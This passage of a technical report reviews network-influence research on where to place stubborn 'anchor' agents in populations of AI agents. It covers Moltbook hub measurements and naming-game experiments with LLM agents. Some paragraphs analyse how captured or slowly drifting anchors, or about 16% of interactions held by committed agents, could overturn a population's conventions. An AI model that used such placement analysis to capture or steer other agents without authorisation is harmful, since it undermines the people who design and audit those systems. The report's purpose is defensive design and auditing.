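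No fast method can always find the best set of anchors, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. Gionis and colleagues prove this using a problem already known to be hard, which is finding a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. Suppose every agent has d links and a starting view of 0 that counts as one more neighbour. An ordinary agent's view can then reach at most d / (d + 1), and only if all its neighbours are anchors. All the ordinary agents reach that level only if the anchors touch every link, so finding the best anchors must be hard too. Boyd and colleagues show that even coming arbitrarily close to the best total is hard.

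These results matter when the number of anchors grows with the group. When the number is small and fixed, a computer can try every combination. A team of 30 agents has 4,060 possible sets of three anchors, and the equations for all of them can be solved in seconds. The greedy method solves the equations only 87 times, but for a team of this size there is little reason to accept its shortfall. It becomes useful for populations of thousands. With either method, the guarantee applies only to the network as measured, so if the measured weights are wrong, the chosen places may not be good ones in the real network.

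### Counting agents above a threshold

A designer may care less about agents' average support for a rule than about how many agents have support above a certain level. For example, an agent might ask before deleting data only if its support for that rule exceeds 0.5. Raising an agent's support from 0.7 to 0.9 would then not change its behavior.

The number of agents above a threshold is still monotone, but it isn't always submodular. For example, an agent might give equal weight to three sources, all at 0. Converting one source brings the agent to 0.33, and the count doesn't change. Converting a second brings it to 0.67, and the count rises by one. The second anchor adds more than the first, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies. The greedy method also has no basis for choosing the first anchor, because no single conversion raises the count.

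Hunter and Zaman offered no guarantee for this count in their first preprint. In the final version, they prove that submodularity can fail, using a line of 50 ordinary agents between a stubborn agent with opinion 0 and one with opinion 1. The threshold is 0.95, and the agents are numbered from 0 to 49, starting beside the stubborn agent with opinion 0. If only agent 0 reads an added anchor, 5 agents are above the threshold. Adding agent 6 as a reader raises the count to 33, a gain of 28. If agents 0 and 1 both read the anchor, 12 agents are above the threshold, and adding agent 6 raises the count to 44, a gain of 32.

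The two goals can also require very different numbers of readers. On the same line, with the threshold at 0.5, one reader is enough to raise the count from 25 to all 50. The greedy method picks the agent with the lowest view, right beside the stubborn agent at 0, and the average is then only about 0.75. When the goal is to raise the average, the method gives the anchor nine readers, all near that end of the line, and the average rises from 0.500 to 0.988. A designer with a threshold in mind should probably run the greedy method for both goals, also test some pairs of places, and keep the set that gives the highest count.

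Hunter and Zaman's third goal is to reduce the variance of the views, bringing the agents closer together. The variance has neither property. If an added anchor at 0 gains readers one by one, starting from the low end of the line, the variance first rises and then falls. The greedy method still did well on this line. With one added anchor at 0 and another at 1, it cut the variance from 0.082 to 0.002 with three reading links. All three went to agents at the ends of the line, where they pulled the most extreme views towards the middle.

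Lines are unusually easy to control because a single agent can block all influence passing along them. Hunter and Zaman also tried a random network of 100 agents with about ten links each, two of them stubborn, with opinions fixed at 0 and 1. Adding an anchor with nine readers raised the average opinion from 0.530 to 0.692. A reader with ten existing sources gives the new anchor only about an eleventh of its weight, and influence can reach the rest of the group by many routes that bypass that reader.

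### Hunter and Zaman on Twitter

For a large-scale test, Hunter and Zaman collected Twitter posts about Brexit and about the Gilets Jaunes, the "yellow vest" protests in France. The Brexit network had 104,755 users and 18.5 million follower links, and the French network had 40,456 users and 2.3 million links. Hunter and Zaman gave accounts that posted more often more weight with their followers. A neural network scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and was right for 86% of the labelled test posts on Brexit and 83% of those on the protests. Hunter and Zaman treated users as stubborn if their posts averaged 0.1 or less, or 0.9 or more. By this rule, 22.6% of users in the Brexit network and 4.9% in the French network counted as stubborn.

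When the model predicted the views of ordinary users from those of the stubborn users alone, its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured views in both networks. This is a good fit for such a simple model, but it is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. People also tend to follow accounts they already agree with, which would produce a correlation even if nobody changed anyone's mind.

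Hunter and Zaman then computed what would happen if they added an anchor at 1 that posted as often as the average ordinary user. With 100 readers chosen by the greedy method, the anchor would have moved 1,197 users above 0.5 in the Brexit network (about twelve per reader, or 1.5% of ordinary users) and 403 in the French one (about four per reader, or 1%). Hunter and Zaman suspect that the anchor moved more users in the Brexit network because more were left to move. Only 7.4% of ordinary Brexit users were already above 0.5, compared with 73.7% in the French network. They plot the effect on the average but don't state its size. The curve rises quickly over the first hundred readers and then more slowly, in a straight line.

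They compared the greedy method with three simple rankings:

| Method | Result for the average view | Result for the number of users above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Best in both networks | Best for Brexit; for the French network, best at first, then levels off |
| Harmonic influence centrality | Second | Levels off for Brexit; catches up with greedy in the French network |
| Number of followers | Third | Third |
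| Posting rate | Worst | Worst |

The greedy method's first place for the average is unsurprising, since Hunter and Zaman scored all four methods with the same equations that the greedy method maximizes. A designer can learn more from the order of the simple rankings. The number of followers measures reach, but not how much weight those followers give the account or whether they already agree. Harmonic influence centrality accounts for the weights and the whole network, but several of the highest-scoring users can still reach the same people.

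Testing every user at every step could take weeks on networks of this size, so Hunter and Zaman computed harmonic influence centrality once and let the greedy method choose only among the 1,000 users with the highest scores. The 63% guarantee doesn't cover this version, because the method can't choose a good place outside those 1,000. Hunter and Zaman consider the plain ranking by harmonic influence centrality a good compromise between quality and speed.

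### When starting views persist

Gionis and colleagues use the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Each starting view acts as one more anchor, so the average remains monotone and submodular, and the greedy method's guarantee still holds.

Choosing anchors by their number of links worked better in three small networks tested by Gionis and colleagues than it did on the line. The networks were friendships among 34 members of a karate club, associations among 62 dolphins, and characters who appear together in *Les Misérables*. Starting views were drawn at random. The greedy method was best, but rankings based on the number of links did nearly as well. One of these counted only links to nodes that weren't yet anchors, to avoid placing anchors next to each other. Picking the agents with the lowest current views was generally worst, followed by picking those with the lowest starting views.

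Only the faster rankings were compared on two large networks of research coauthors. The goal was to promote data mining. Each researcher's starting view was the share of eight data-mining keywords that appeared in the tags or titles of their papers. In a network of 45,329 researchers, ranking them by both many links and a low starting view clearly beat ranking them by links alone. In another, with 635,585 researchers, the two rankings did almost equally well because the researchers with the most links already had low starting views. Before relying on the number of links, a designer can plot each agent's links against its starting view. If the best-connected agents already support the rule, anchors will have more effect elsewhere in the network.

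Gionis and colleagues also consider a designer who changes an agent's starting view to 1 but leaves the agent open to influence. For AI agents, this would be like rewriting a private system prompt without fixing the agent's answers. In their version of the rule, every starting view has the same weight as one link of unit strength. If links also have equal strength in both directions and no agent is fully stubborn, the settled views add up to the same total as the starting views. Position then has no effect on the average, and the best agents to change are those with the lowest starting views. Raising an agent's starting view from 0.2 to 1 adds 0.8 to the total whether the agent is a hub or a leaf.

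This result doesn't apply to the support team, where the memory store is a rival anchor and some links run one way. But it shows that an agent's position can matter a great deal when the designer fixes its answers and hardly at all when the designer only changes its starting answer.

### Agents that copy

In the voter model, a view is always 0 or 1, and an agent updates by copying a randomly chosen neighbour. In 2013, Yildiz and co-authors studied where to place stubborn agents under this rule. An agent's long-run chance of holding 1 is the average of its neighbours' chances, so these chances obey the same equations as the settled views of agents that average their neighbours' views. The best places are therefore the same, and the same guarantee applies. Rules that require several sources to agree before an agent changes its view can favour other places.

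The expected number of agents at 1 is the sum of their chances of being at 1, which is submodular, unlike the number of averaging agents above a threshold. So if AI agents switch between following a rule and breaking it, with no position in between, a designer can use the greedy method to maximize the expected number that follow it.

The budget can change which agents are worth targeting. Shirzadi and colleagues describe work by Romero Moreno and colleagues on the voter model in networks with a few very large hubs, where some agents are more stubborn than others. The best strategies mainly targeted the stubborn agents when the budget was large or their stubbornness was low, and the ordinary agents when the budget was small or the stubborn agents were very stubborn.

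## Checking whether the hub is the right place

In the plain voter model, where no agent is stubborn, the advantage of starting at a hub can be calculated exactly. A connected group eventually agrees, and the probability that it agrees on a given view is the combined influence share of the agents that start with that view. This share is their link counts added together, divided by twice the number of links in the network. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) gives this as a known result. In a network of 100 links, a view that starts only at a hub with 20 links wins with probability 0.1, while a view that starts only at a leaf, which has one link, wins with probability 0.005.

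The argument for capturing hubs can fail when some agents never change their views, when agents drift back to a view of their own, when they ignore views far from theirs, or when they wait for several contacts to agree. Choosing the hub also matters less in practice if a few extra stubborn agents at random places do as well as one at the hub.

### Contacts that never move

Suppose agent A links to agent B and to five rival anchors. B links to A, to one rival anchor and to three ordinary agents that have no other links. All links have equal strength, and every ordinary agent is fully open to influence.

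```
5 RIVAL ANCHORS ─── A ─── B ─── 1 RIVAL ANCHOR
                          │
                  3 ORDINARY AGENTS
```

A has six links and B has five, so a ranking by number of links puts A first. If the designer fixes A at 1, B's settled view b satisfies

b = (1 + 0 + 3b) / 5

which gives b = 0.5. The three outer agents copy B, so the views of the remaining ordinary agents add up to 2.0. If the designer fixes B instead, the three outer agents go to 1 and A settles at 1/6, for a sum of 3.17.

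A's links to the rivals raise its rank but not its score. With fifty rivals around it, A would have 51 links, and fixing it would still yield 2.0. B's lead is larger if the designer can only add an anchor for one agent to read. A would give that anchor a seventh of its weight, for a total of 0.46, while B would give it a sixth, for a total of 1.47.

Someone who favours hubs could fairly object that A isn't one. Stubborn agents read nobody, so A has one reader in the influence network and B has four. A looks like a hub only if we count links instead of readers.

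Counting only ordinary readers can also mislead. Without the rival next to B, A becomes the better place, with a sum of 4 against 3.17 for B. An anchor beside the rivals now cuts them off from everyone else, as on the line with a rival at one end. Harmonic influence centrality ranks the two agents correctly in both versions.

### Agents that slip back

*Resisting Influence* (Brede, Restocchi and Stein, 2018) changes the voter model so that agents can return to a native view, 0. When an agent updates, it reverts to 0 with probability q and otherwise copies a random source. A designer tries to keep agents at 1 by giving some of them an extra source that always holds 1. An agent's long-run probability of being at 1 is (1 − q) times the average of its sources' probabilities. This is the Friedkin–Johnsen equation with a susceptibility of 1 − q and a starting view of 0, so the results also apply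 to agents that average their sources' views but have a built-in lean toward 0.

The best targets depend on q. For a star with 15 leaves, Brede and colleagues compare adding an anchor that the hub reads with adding one that a leaf reads. The first two columns of results below follow from their equations. The last two give the results when the designer fixes the hub or the leaf itself. All figures are sums over the ordinary agents.

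| Chance q of slipping back | Hub reads an added anchor | Leaf reads an added anchor | Hub becomes the anchor | Leaf becomes the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 2.20 | 13.5 | 3.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 10.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0.11 |

An added anchor influences a leaf more than it influences the hub, because it is one of only two sources for the leaf but one of 16 for the hub. The hub is still the better place for it at low q because the hub has better access to the rest of the group. When q is high, influence fades so quickly with each step that the designer does better to influence one leaf strongly. In large stars, the better place changes from the hub to a leaf near q = 0.5.

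Brede and colleagues found the same switch in simulated networks of 1,000 agents with a few large hubs and an average of three links per agent. Their search moved the extra sources from agent to agent and kept each move that didn't lower the share of agents at 1. At low q, the best placement always included the largest hubs. Above a critical q, it abruptly excluded them, and at high q it consisted of the agents with the fewest links. The best placement typically beat a random one by at most 40–50%, and at high q even the best placement had little influence in absolute terms.

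They also show that slipping back has the same effect as adding a rival that every agent reads, weighted at q / (1 − q) times the agent's other sources combined. At q = 0.5, the rival has as much weight as everything else the agent reads. For a hub with 100 links, that is about 100 times the weight of the designer's single link, which is why adding that link achieves so little.

The last two columns of the table show the strongest case for capturing hubs. If the designer can fix the hub's own view, the hub's many sources no longer matter, and in the star, fixing the hub works better than fixing a leaf at every q between 0 and 1. Brede and colleagues also gave every added source the same strength, and they acknowledge that a designer who could vary the strength might do better with a very strong source at the hub.

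The links in these networks run both ways, so an agent with many readers also has many sources. Among AI agents, the two numbers often differ. An agent is harder to move when it reads more sources, and moving it has more benefit when more agents read it. An agent with two sources and fifty readers would therefore be a good target even at high q.

The switch from hubs to low-degree agents happens more readily in networks where hubs mostly link to other hubs, because each hub's neighbours are then also hard to move. Hubs stay the best targets for longer in networks with more unequal numbers of links. *Transmission errors and influence maximization in the voter model* (2019), by the same three researchers, reports a similar switch when agents sometimes copy a view wrongly. In that case, the range in which hubs are best shrinks as the competing influencers' resources grow.

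Time can have a similar effect without any slipping back. In *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (2018), also by Brede, Restocchi and Stein, agents with few links are the best targets over short periods and hubs are the best over long ones. In the 15-leaf star with averaging agents that all start at 0, adding an anchor at a leaf raises the sum of the agents' opinions to 0.50 after one round, compared with 0.06 for an anchor at the hub. After two rounds, the sum is 0.53 with the anchor at a leaf and 1.00 with it at the hub. In a star, then, an anchor at a leaf might be the better choice only for a team that stops after a single exchange.

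### Agents that ignore distant views

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, an agent averages only those neighbours' views that are close enough to its own. *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to test where stubborn agents have the most effect. Its main networks had 1,000 agents in small communities, and each agent had 20 links on average and at most 200. Starting views were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each agent had its own limit on how distant a view it would consider, drawn uniformly from 0.05 to 0.25.

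Under these settings, even agents with the widest limit listen to an anchor at 1 only if their own views are already at least 0.75. Averaged over all the limits, 15% of the anchor's neighbours listen at the start. A hub with 200 links therefore starts with about 30 listeners, and it can affect the other 170 only if other agents first move their views closer to 1.

Tarantino and colleagues converted between 1 and 20 of the 1,000 agents into anchors, and chose them at random or by one of seven rankings:

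- degree, the number of links
- strength, the total weight of those links
- PageRank, which gives more credit for links to well-connected agents
- betweenness, the share of shortest paths that pass through the agent
- salience, which measures how often the agent's links lie on the shortest paths from each agent to all the others
- k-coreness and s-coreness, which measure how deeply the agent sits in a densely connected core, by number or weight of links

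Each combination was simulated 50 times on each of 20 networks. With anchors fixed at 1, ranking by salience, betweenness or PageRank did best, and degree and strength came close. With few anchors, the final average was about 0.65 for the better rankings and 0.55 for the weaker ones. With more anchors, the gap narrowed, with averages of about 0.70 and 0.65. Going from 10 anchors to 20 added little, because the anchors had already attracted the agents within reach. The rest of the population stayed near 0, much as it would have without any anchors.

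The results were very different when the anchors started at 0.5 and rose to 1 in steps of 0.1. An anchor at 0.5 is initially within range of about 30% of its neighbours, twice as many as an anchor at 1, and the agents it moves can then move others. A single anchor brought at least 85% of the population to within 0.05 of 1, almost wherever it sat in the network.

With 20 moving anchors, random placement and the two coreness rankings did better than the rest. The other rankings put anchors where they quickly pulled many agents to 0.5. Those agents formed a tight cluster out of range of the agents near 0, who stayed behind when the anchors moved on. Anchors in less influential positions pulled agents more slowly, which gave more of the population time to join.

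For an anchor that states a fixed rule, these results don't count much against hubs. Bounded confidence limited the anchors' reach from every position, and ranking by degree still clearly beat choosing at random. The gradual method would also be an odd choice for a designer, since the anchor would have to start by giving the rule only half-hearted support. The method matters more to an auditor, because a captured anchor that drifts slowly could take far more agents with it than one that changes suddenly, and it might do so from an unremarkable position. Auditors should therefore compare an anchor's view with the one the designer approved, not just with its view at the last check.

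Tarantino and colleagues tested one family of networks and one update rule. It isn't clear whether language-model agents follow this rule. Dhayalkar found that some updates move away from a distant peer, which suggests that distance affects these agents, but moving away from a peer is different from ignoring it.

### Agents that wait for several contacts

A disease is a simple contagion because it can pass through a single contact. A view spreads as a complex contagion if agents adopt it only after several of their contacts have. The number of contacts an agent requires is its threshold.

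With a threshold of 2, a hub can be a very poor place for an anchor. Suppose 100 agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and a hub is linked to every fifth agent, so that it has 20 links and nobody else has more than five. Anchors at the hub and at one of its contacts convert nobody, because no other agent is linked to both. Anchors at two neighbouring agents in the ring convert everyone, because the next agent along is linked to both and adopts, which gives the agent after it two adopting contacts, and so on round the ring. The hub adopts once two of its contacts have.

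In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) built a ranking for this kind of spread. They treat an agent and its contacts as a neighbourhood and measure the width of the bridge from one neighbourhood to another. The width is the number of agents that belong to both, plus the number in the second that have a link into the first. A contagion can cross if the width is at least the threshold. An agent's complex centrality is the average length of the chains of wide enough bridges that lead from its neighbourhood to the other agents. Agents that no chain reaches count as 0, so a high score mostly means that the agent can reach many others, although longer chains also raise it.

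They tested complex centrality in simulations on 74 friendship networks from American schools, with thresholds from 2 to 6. Each run began with the top-ranked student and just enough of that student's friends, chosen at random, to meet the threshold. Students with the highest complex centrality produced significantly more adopters than those with the highest degree, betweenness, eigenvector centrality (which, like PageRank, rewards links to well-connected nodes), k-coreness or percolation centrality (which favours nodes whose removal would break up the network). The choice of ranking mattered only at thresholds from 2 to 6. With a threshold of 1, adoption spread through the whole school whichever ranking was used, and above 6, hardly anything spread from anywhere.

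Guilbeault and Centola also studied how a microfinance programme spread through 43 Indian villages. Among the households that had introduced the programme, those with the highest complex centrality were the only top-ranked group whose contacts joined at a significantly higher rate than the baseline. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because households were not randomly assigned to their positions and the researchers had to estimate the thresholds.

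A threshold can also be a fraction of an agent's contacts. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, mostly used an average threshold of 0.18. At that level, one adopter can convert an agent with up to five contacts, while an agent with 20 contacts needs four. A hub is therefore harder to convert than most agents, but once it adopts, it puts pressure on many more agents than they would.

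Watts and Dodds simulated cascades (chains of adoption) in networks of 10,000 people. They compared cascades started by someone in the top tenth by influence with those started by an average person. When people influenced three others on average, those in the top tenth influenced about six, yet their cascades were barely larger. If the network allowed large cascades at all, almost anyone could start one. Large cascades depended on enough easily converted people being linked to each other.

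Hubs mattered most in networks with barely enough links for large cascades. When influence in these networks was very unequal, the most influential tenth of people started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. But in some networks made up of tight groups, their cascades were smaller than average, because influential people were mostly linked to others who were also hard to convert.

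Watts and Dodds start each cascade by converting the first person from outside, so their modest figures already include the advantage a designer gains by fixing the hub instead of having to convert it. A better argument for the hub is that an anchor there permanently supplies one of the contacts that each of its readers needs. In the ring, if all 100 agents had links to the hub, anchors at the hub and at any one other agent would convert everyone. The hub therefore works well when its readers also read each other, but in a pure star with a threshold of 2 it converts nobody, because its readers have no other contacts.

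Hubs that are hard to convert are also useful for defense. An ordinary agent with many sources and a fractional threshold won't abandon a rule just because one or two of those sources do.

A field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi supports careful placement, though not placement by number of links. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) found that training farmers in central positions was important for spreading a new farming technique. Their results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. This need can make the position of the trained farmers more important.

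It is often hard to tell whether a contagion is simple or complex. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) points out that even studies cited as evidence of complex contagion find a substantial chance of adoption after one contact. A designer should measure how agents respond to one, two and three agreeing sources before ruling out the hub.

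### More anchors instead of better places

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi find in *Just a Few Seeds More* (2018) that, for a wide range of networks, informing people at random works as well as informing the best possible choice of people, provided one informs very few extra. This result assumes the independent cascade model, in which each informed person gets one chance to tell each uninformed neighbour, each attempt succeeds with the same fixed probability, and nobody forgets what they have heard or argues for the opposite.

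In a very large star network where each attempt to pass on a message succeeds half the time, a message that starts at the hub reaches about half the leaves. If it starts at one random leaf, it reaches the hub only half the time, so on average it reaches about a quarter of the leaves. If it starts at six random leaves, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them passes it to the hub, so the result is almost as good as starting at the hub. A hub has so many neighbours that random starting points are likely to include some of them, and the message then reaches the hub through them.

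Akbarpour and colleagues prove their main result against a rival planner who knows both the network and which attempts will succeed. The result holds for several large classes of random networks, including some with a few very large hubs. In simulations based on the Indian village data, 11 random households did nearly as well as 10 central ones. In networks of Chinese rice farmers, with only two rounds of communication, six random farmers did nearly as well as five central ones. In the version Akbarpour and colleagues published in 2025, the result is that either a few more random seeds do better than the best seeds, or even the best seeds don't spread the message far.

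The case for hubs is much stronger when there are rivals. Suppose the agents in a large star average their sources' views, and r leaves are rival anchors at 0. If the designer places m anchors at 1 on other leaves, every ordinary agent settles at m / (m + r). Against one rival, six anchors bring them to 0.86. Against ten rivals, the designer needs 90 anchors to reach 0.9, while one anchor at the hub brings every ordinary leaf to 1.

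Akbarpour and colleagues themselves name two cases in which position can be essential. The first is spread under a threshold rule, where random seeds do poorly even if a few more are added. The second is preventing spread, as with vaccination, where central people may be the ones to protect. Many anchors are meant to do the second, since the designer wants to keep a group from leaving a view it already holds.

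The cost of mapping a network also matters less with AI agents. That cost is part of the argument for random seeds, and Akbarpour and colleagues cite an estimate of about $190,000 and more than eight months for 120 Indian villages. The designer of an agent system can get most of this information from logs for very little money. Adding anchors also has a drawback, because each one must be protected from capture.

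When every agent can read every other, no position is better than another, so the number of agents holding a view matters instead. But adding a few more may achieve nothing if agents follow a majority rule, which Shirzadi and colleagues describe as each agent taking the view that most of its sources hold. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues study a version in which an agent samples two others and joins the majority of the three. They also let agents that hold the preferred view update less often. If those agents update half as often as the rest, their formula gives a tipping point of one third. In a large group, the preferred view almost certainly wins if it starts above that share and almost certainly loses if it starts below. If agents simply copy one another instead, with the same difference in updating, the preferred view almost certainly wins from any fixed starting share.

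### Where to look first

| How agents revise their views | Place to try first |
|---|---|
| Average or copy their sources, with nobody stubborn | The hub |
| Average or copy their sources, with rival anchors | The node with the highest harmonic influence centrality |
| Copy, but slip back to a native view | The hub, if the designer can fix its view or slipping back is rare; otherwise agents with few sources |
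| Ignore distant views | For a fixed anchor, nodes with high betweenness, salience or PageRank, with the hub close behind; for a gradually moving one, almost anywhere |
| Adopt after a set number of contacts | Neighbouring agents in overlapping groups, or a hub whose readers also read each other |
| Adopt after a set fraction of contacts | The hub, if large cascades are only just possible; otherwise almost anywhere among easily converted agents |
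| Pass on a message with a fixed chance, with no rivals | A few more places than planned, chosen at random |

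## Measuring the effect of hubs in populations of language-model agents

The case for capturing hubs has so far relied on equations, simulations of agents with simple rules, and studies of people. It applies to language-model agents only if their networks have hubs and capturing those hubs influences the group.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is a good place to look for hubs. Agents post, comment and vote there in topic groups, much as people do on Reddit, while the people who run them mostly watch. An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, so the influence network has an arrow from the post's author to the commenter. This network is only approximate, because it misses agents that read without commenting, and because the platform could not guarantee that an AI agent was behind every account.

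### Hubs on Moltbook

The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 if every agent has the same amount of something and approaches 1 if a single agent has it all. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.839 for the number of posts and comments each agent wrote in the platform's first three and a half days. This measures how concentrated the writing was, which is a poor guide to who had readers. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports 1,009 posts and 1,624 comments from the busiest account over 30 days. An account named eudaemon_0 drew 3,191 comments with three posts.

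Attention is even more concentrated than output. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two over twelve days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that, in a snapshot from 2 February, a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all comments and replies. Well-connected agents also interacted mostly with poorly connected ones, more than would happen by chance given the unequal numbers of links. That pattern favours hubs as places for an anchor, since Brede and colleagues found that hubs stop being the best targets sooner when they mostly link to each other.

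Mukherjee and colleagues report that the top 1% of agents held about 46% of the betweenness in one of their graphs, but only 12% of the degree. A few agents therefore seem to lie on many of the shortest paths between the others. But two agents are linked in this graph if they took part in the same burst of activity, which by default means that at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes. Two agents can be linked without either having read anything the other wrote. The figure shows that a few agents were active alongside many different groups, but not that views travelled through them.

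Which agents count as hubs also depends on whether they are ranked by degree or betweenness. Price and colleagues ranked agents by both measures in a graph that links agents who posted in the same topic group, and only four agents appeared in both top tens.

### Hubs that change from day to day

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for agents that stayed influential. They built a graph of comments and replies for each day and ranked the agents by PageRank. Each day, fewer than ten agents scored clearly above the rest, and these agents changed from day to day.

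A graph that pools a whole month can still show strong concentration. Suppose ten agents take turns, so that each has 100 readers on one day and none on the other nine. Each daily graph has one hub, but the pooled graph has ten and doesn't show that each had readers for only one day.

Pooling can distort betweenness even more. If an agent joins one group on Monday and another on Friday, all the pooled paths between the two groups may run through it, even if it was an ordinary member of both. Some pooled paths could not have carried anything. If C read B on Monday and B first read A on Friday, the pooled graph has a path from A to C, but nothing A wrote could have reached C that way.

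The account eudaemon_0 shows how little a hub in pooled data may matter. It received more comments than any other account in the data of Li and colleagues, but its 4,462 were only about 0.25% of the total. In the *MoltGraph* data, 2,489 of the 3,191 comments it received were on a single post, so the hub was closer to being that post than the agent that wrote it. Most accounts were not active long enough to keep an audience. Price and colleagues found that the median account was active for two and a half minutes.

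The evidence against lasting hubs comes from a period of unusually fast growth. The daily graphs of Li and colleagues grew from 19 agents on 28 January to more than 23,000 a week later, and so many newcomers would unsettle any ranking. An older platform might have steadier hubs, but a designer who places an anchor at the current hub of an open platform should check a week later whether other agents still read it. A team with an orchestrator doesn't have this problem, because the orchestrator's role keeps the other agents reading it.

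An agent can also have readers without influencing them. Li and colleagues compared each post an agent commented on with the 20 posts that agent wrote before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the other agent's post than the earlier ones were. The test compares whole posts, so it could miss an agent that changed its mind on one question while still writing about its usual subjects. But the result means that the Moltbook maps are evidence about exposure, and evidence about influence has to come from an experiment.

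### Overturning a convention from different places

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran such an experiment on simulated populations of 10,000 agents. The agents played the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population, but the population usually settles on one word as its convention.

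The simulation used tables from earlier work by Flint and co-authors instead of querying a model at every step. They had described every possible memory to a model and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. With two words and five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so a table can hold a model's complete behaviour in this game. The tables came from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Simulations based on them had closely matched runs with the live models.

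To test a convention, Passaro and colleagues started the population in full agreement on one word and made some agents always say the other word. These committed agents are what this report calls stubborn agents. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs, with 200 runs for each share tried. The researchers placed the committed agents at the nodes with the most links, at the nodes with the fewest, or at random nodes. Eleven word pairs, four models and two directions (each word in turn as the convention) give 88 critical fractions for each placement.

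On the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median critical fraction was 2.6% with committed agents at the hubs, 16.0% with them at random nodes and 34.9% with them at low-degree nodes. On a network where most agents had four or five links, the medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%. The critical fraction was never higher for hubs than for random nodes, and never higher for random nodes than for low-degree nodes.

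Random placement on the unequal network takes 1,600 agents to do what 260 can do at the hubs, so the claim that a few more random seeds can replace careful placement does not hold here. The result also differs from the threshold models in which a single hub converts nobody, because one hub can give a naming-game agent the repeated experience of the new word that it needs before switching. Five meetings with the same committed hub fill the agent's memory as well as meetings with five different agents would.

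### Counting interactions instead of agents

The three medians are very different shares of the population but almost equal shares of the links. Each link has two ends, so 10,000 agents with an average of 8.64 links have 86,400 link ends.

| Place of the committed agents | Agents needed | Average links | Link ends held | Share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 260 | 54 | 14,040 | 16.3% |
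| Random nodes | 1,600 | 8.64 | 13,824 | 16.0% |
| Low-degree nodes | 3,490 | 4.1 | 14,309 | 16.6% |

The average numbers of links for hubs and low-degree nodes are estimates based on figures that Passaro and colleagues give for groups of nodes. The 2.5% of agents with 36 or more links average 54.81 links. The half of the population with four or five links averages 4.36, and nearly all of the least connected 35% have four. The same calculation for the more even network gives about 13% for each placement.

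Link ends matter because of how the simulation picks pairs of agents. It appears to have used the study's main rule, which draws a random link at each step and lets the agents at both ends interact. Under this rule, an agent with 54 links takes part in 13 times as many interactions as an agent with 4.1. The networks also join their links at random, so the chance that an ordinary agent's partner is committed equals the committed agents' share of all link ends. That chance is the same whether the share belongs to 260 hubs or to 3,490 low-degree nodes. The share of link ends plays the same part here as in the simplest averaging model, where it equals the influence share.

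A separate measurement supports the idea that hubs matter because they interact more. While a population was still settling on a word, hubs usually reached a given rate of successful matches slightly before low-degree nodes. Passaro and colleagues then reshuffled all the links before every interaction, so each agent kept its number of links but got new partners every time. The hubs' lead in reaching an 80% success rate barely changed, so it came mostly from how often they interacted rather than from who their neighbours were.

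The rule of thumb that 16% of interactions overturns a convention is calculated from three pooled medians, which needn't come from the same model or word pair. Individual cases fit it less well. For QwQ and the words "husband" and "wife", in the easier direction, the critical fraction was 7.0% of agents at hubs, or roughly 29% of link ends. In the other two placements it was 21.8% and 39.0% of agents, or roughly 22% and 19% of link ends. Hubs still required by far the fewest agents, but a larger share of the interactions.

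The threshold also varies widely. Committed agents overturned three QwQ conventions only when they made up at least 97% of the population, regardless of where they sat in the network. Switching the same three word pairs in the opposite direction took far fewer committed agents. An auditor can use the share of interactions to compare positions, but has to measure what share is needed to overturn a particular convention in a particular model.

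Hubs would probably have less influence if the simulation paired agents differently. If it first picked a random agent and then one of that agent's neighbours, an agent with 54 links would take part in only about five times as many interactions as one with 4.1. Passaro and colleagues tried this rule when measuring the speed of agreement, but apparently not when studying committed agents. In a real system, counting the messages that agents read would identify hubs better than counting their contacts, because an agent with a hundred contacts may have time to answer only five of them.

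Placing the designer's anchors at the 260 best-connected nodes would also make an attack harder. An attacker who needs 16% of the link ends would have to collect them from less connected agents, which would take about 600 agents instead of 260, even before counting the anchors' own influence. This is only an estimate, because Passaro and colleagues didn't run committed agents on both sides. But if an attacker captured those 260 anchors, they would be enough to overturn the median convention.

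### Exceptions, mostly from Llama

For two word pairs, Llama's convention collapsed in one direction without any committed agents, so there was no stable convention to attack. In the other nine pairs, very few committed agents were often enough to overturn the weaker convention (the one a fully connected population tends not to choose). In six of the nine, it took between 1 and 32 out of 10,000. The search for the critical fraction used steps of about 1%, which is too coarse to separate the placements reliably when so few agents are needed. The order from hubs to low-degree nodes still held in all nine pairs.

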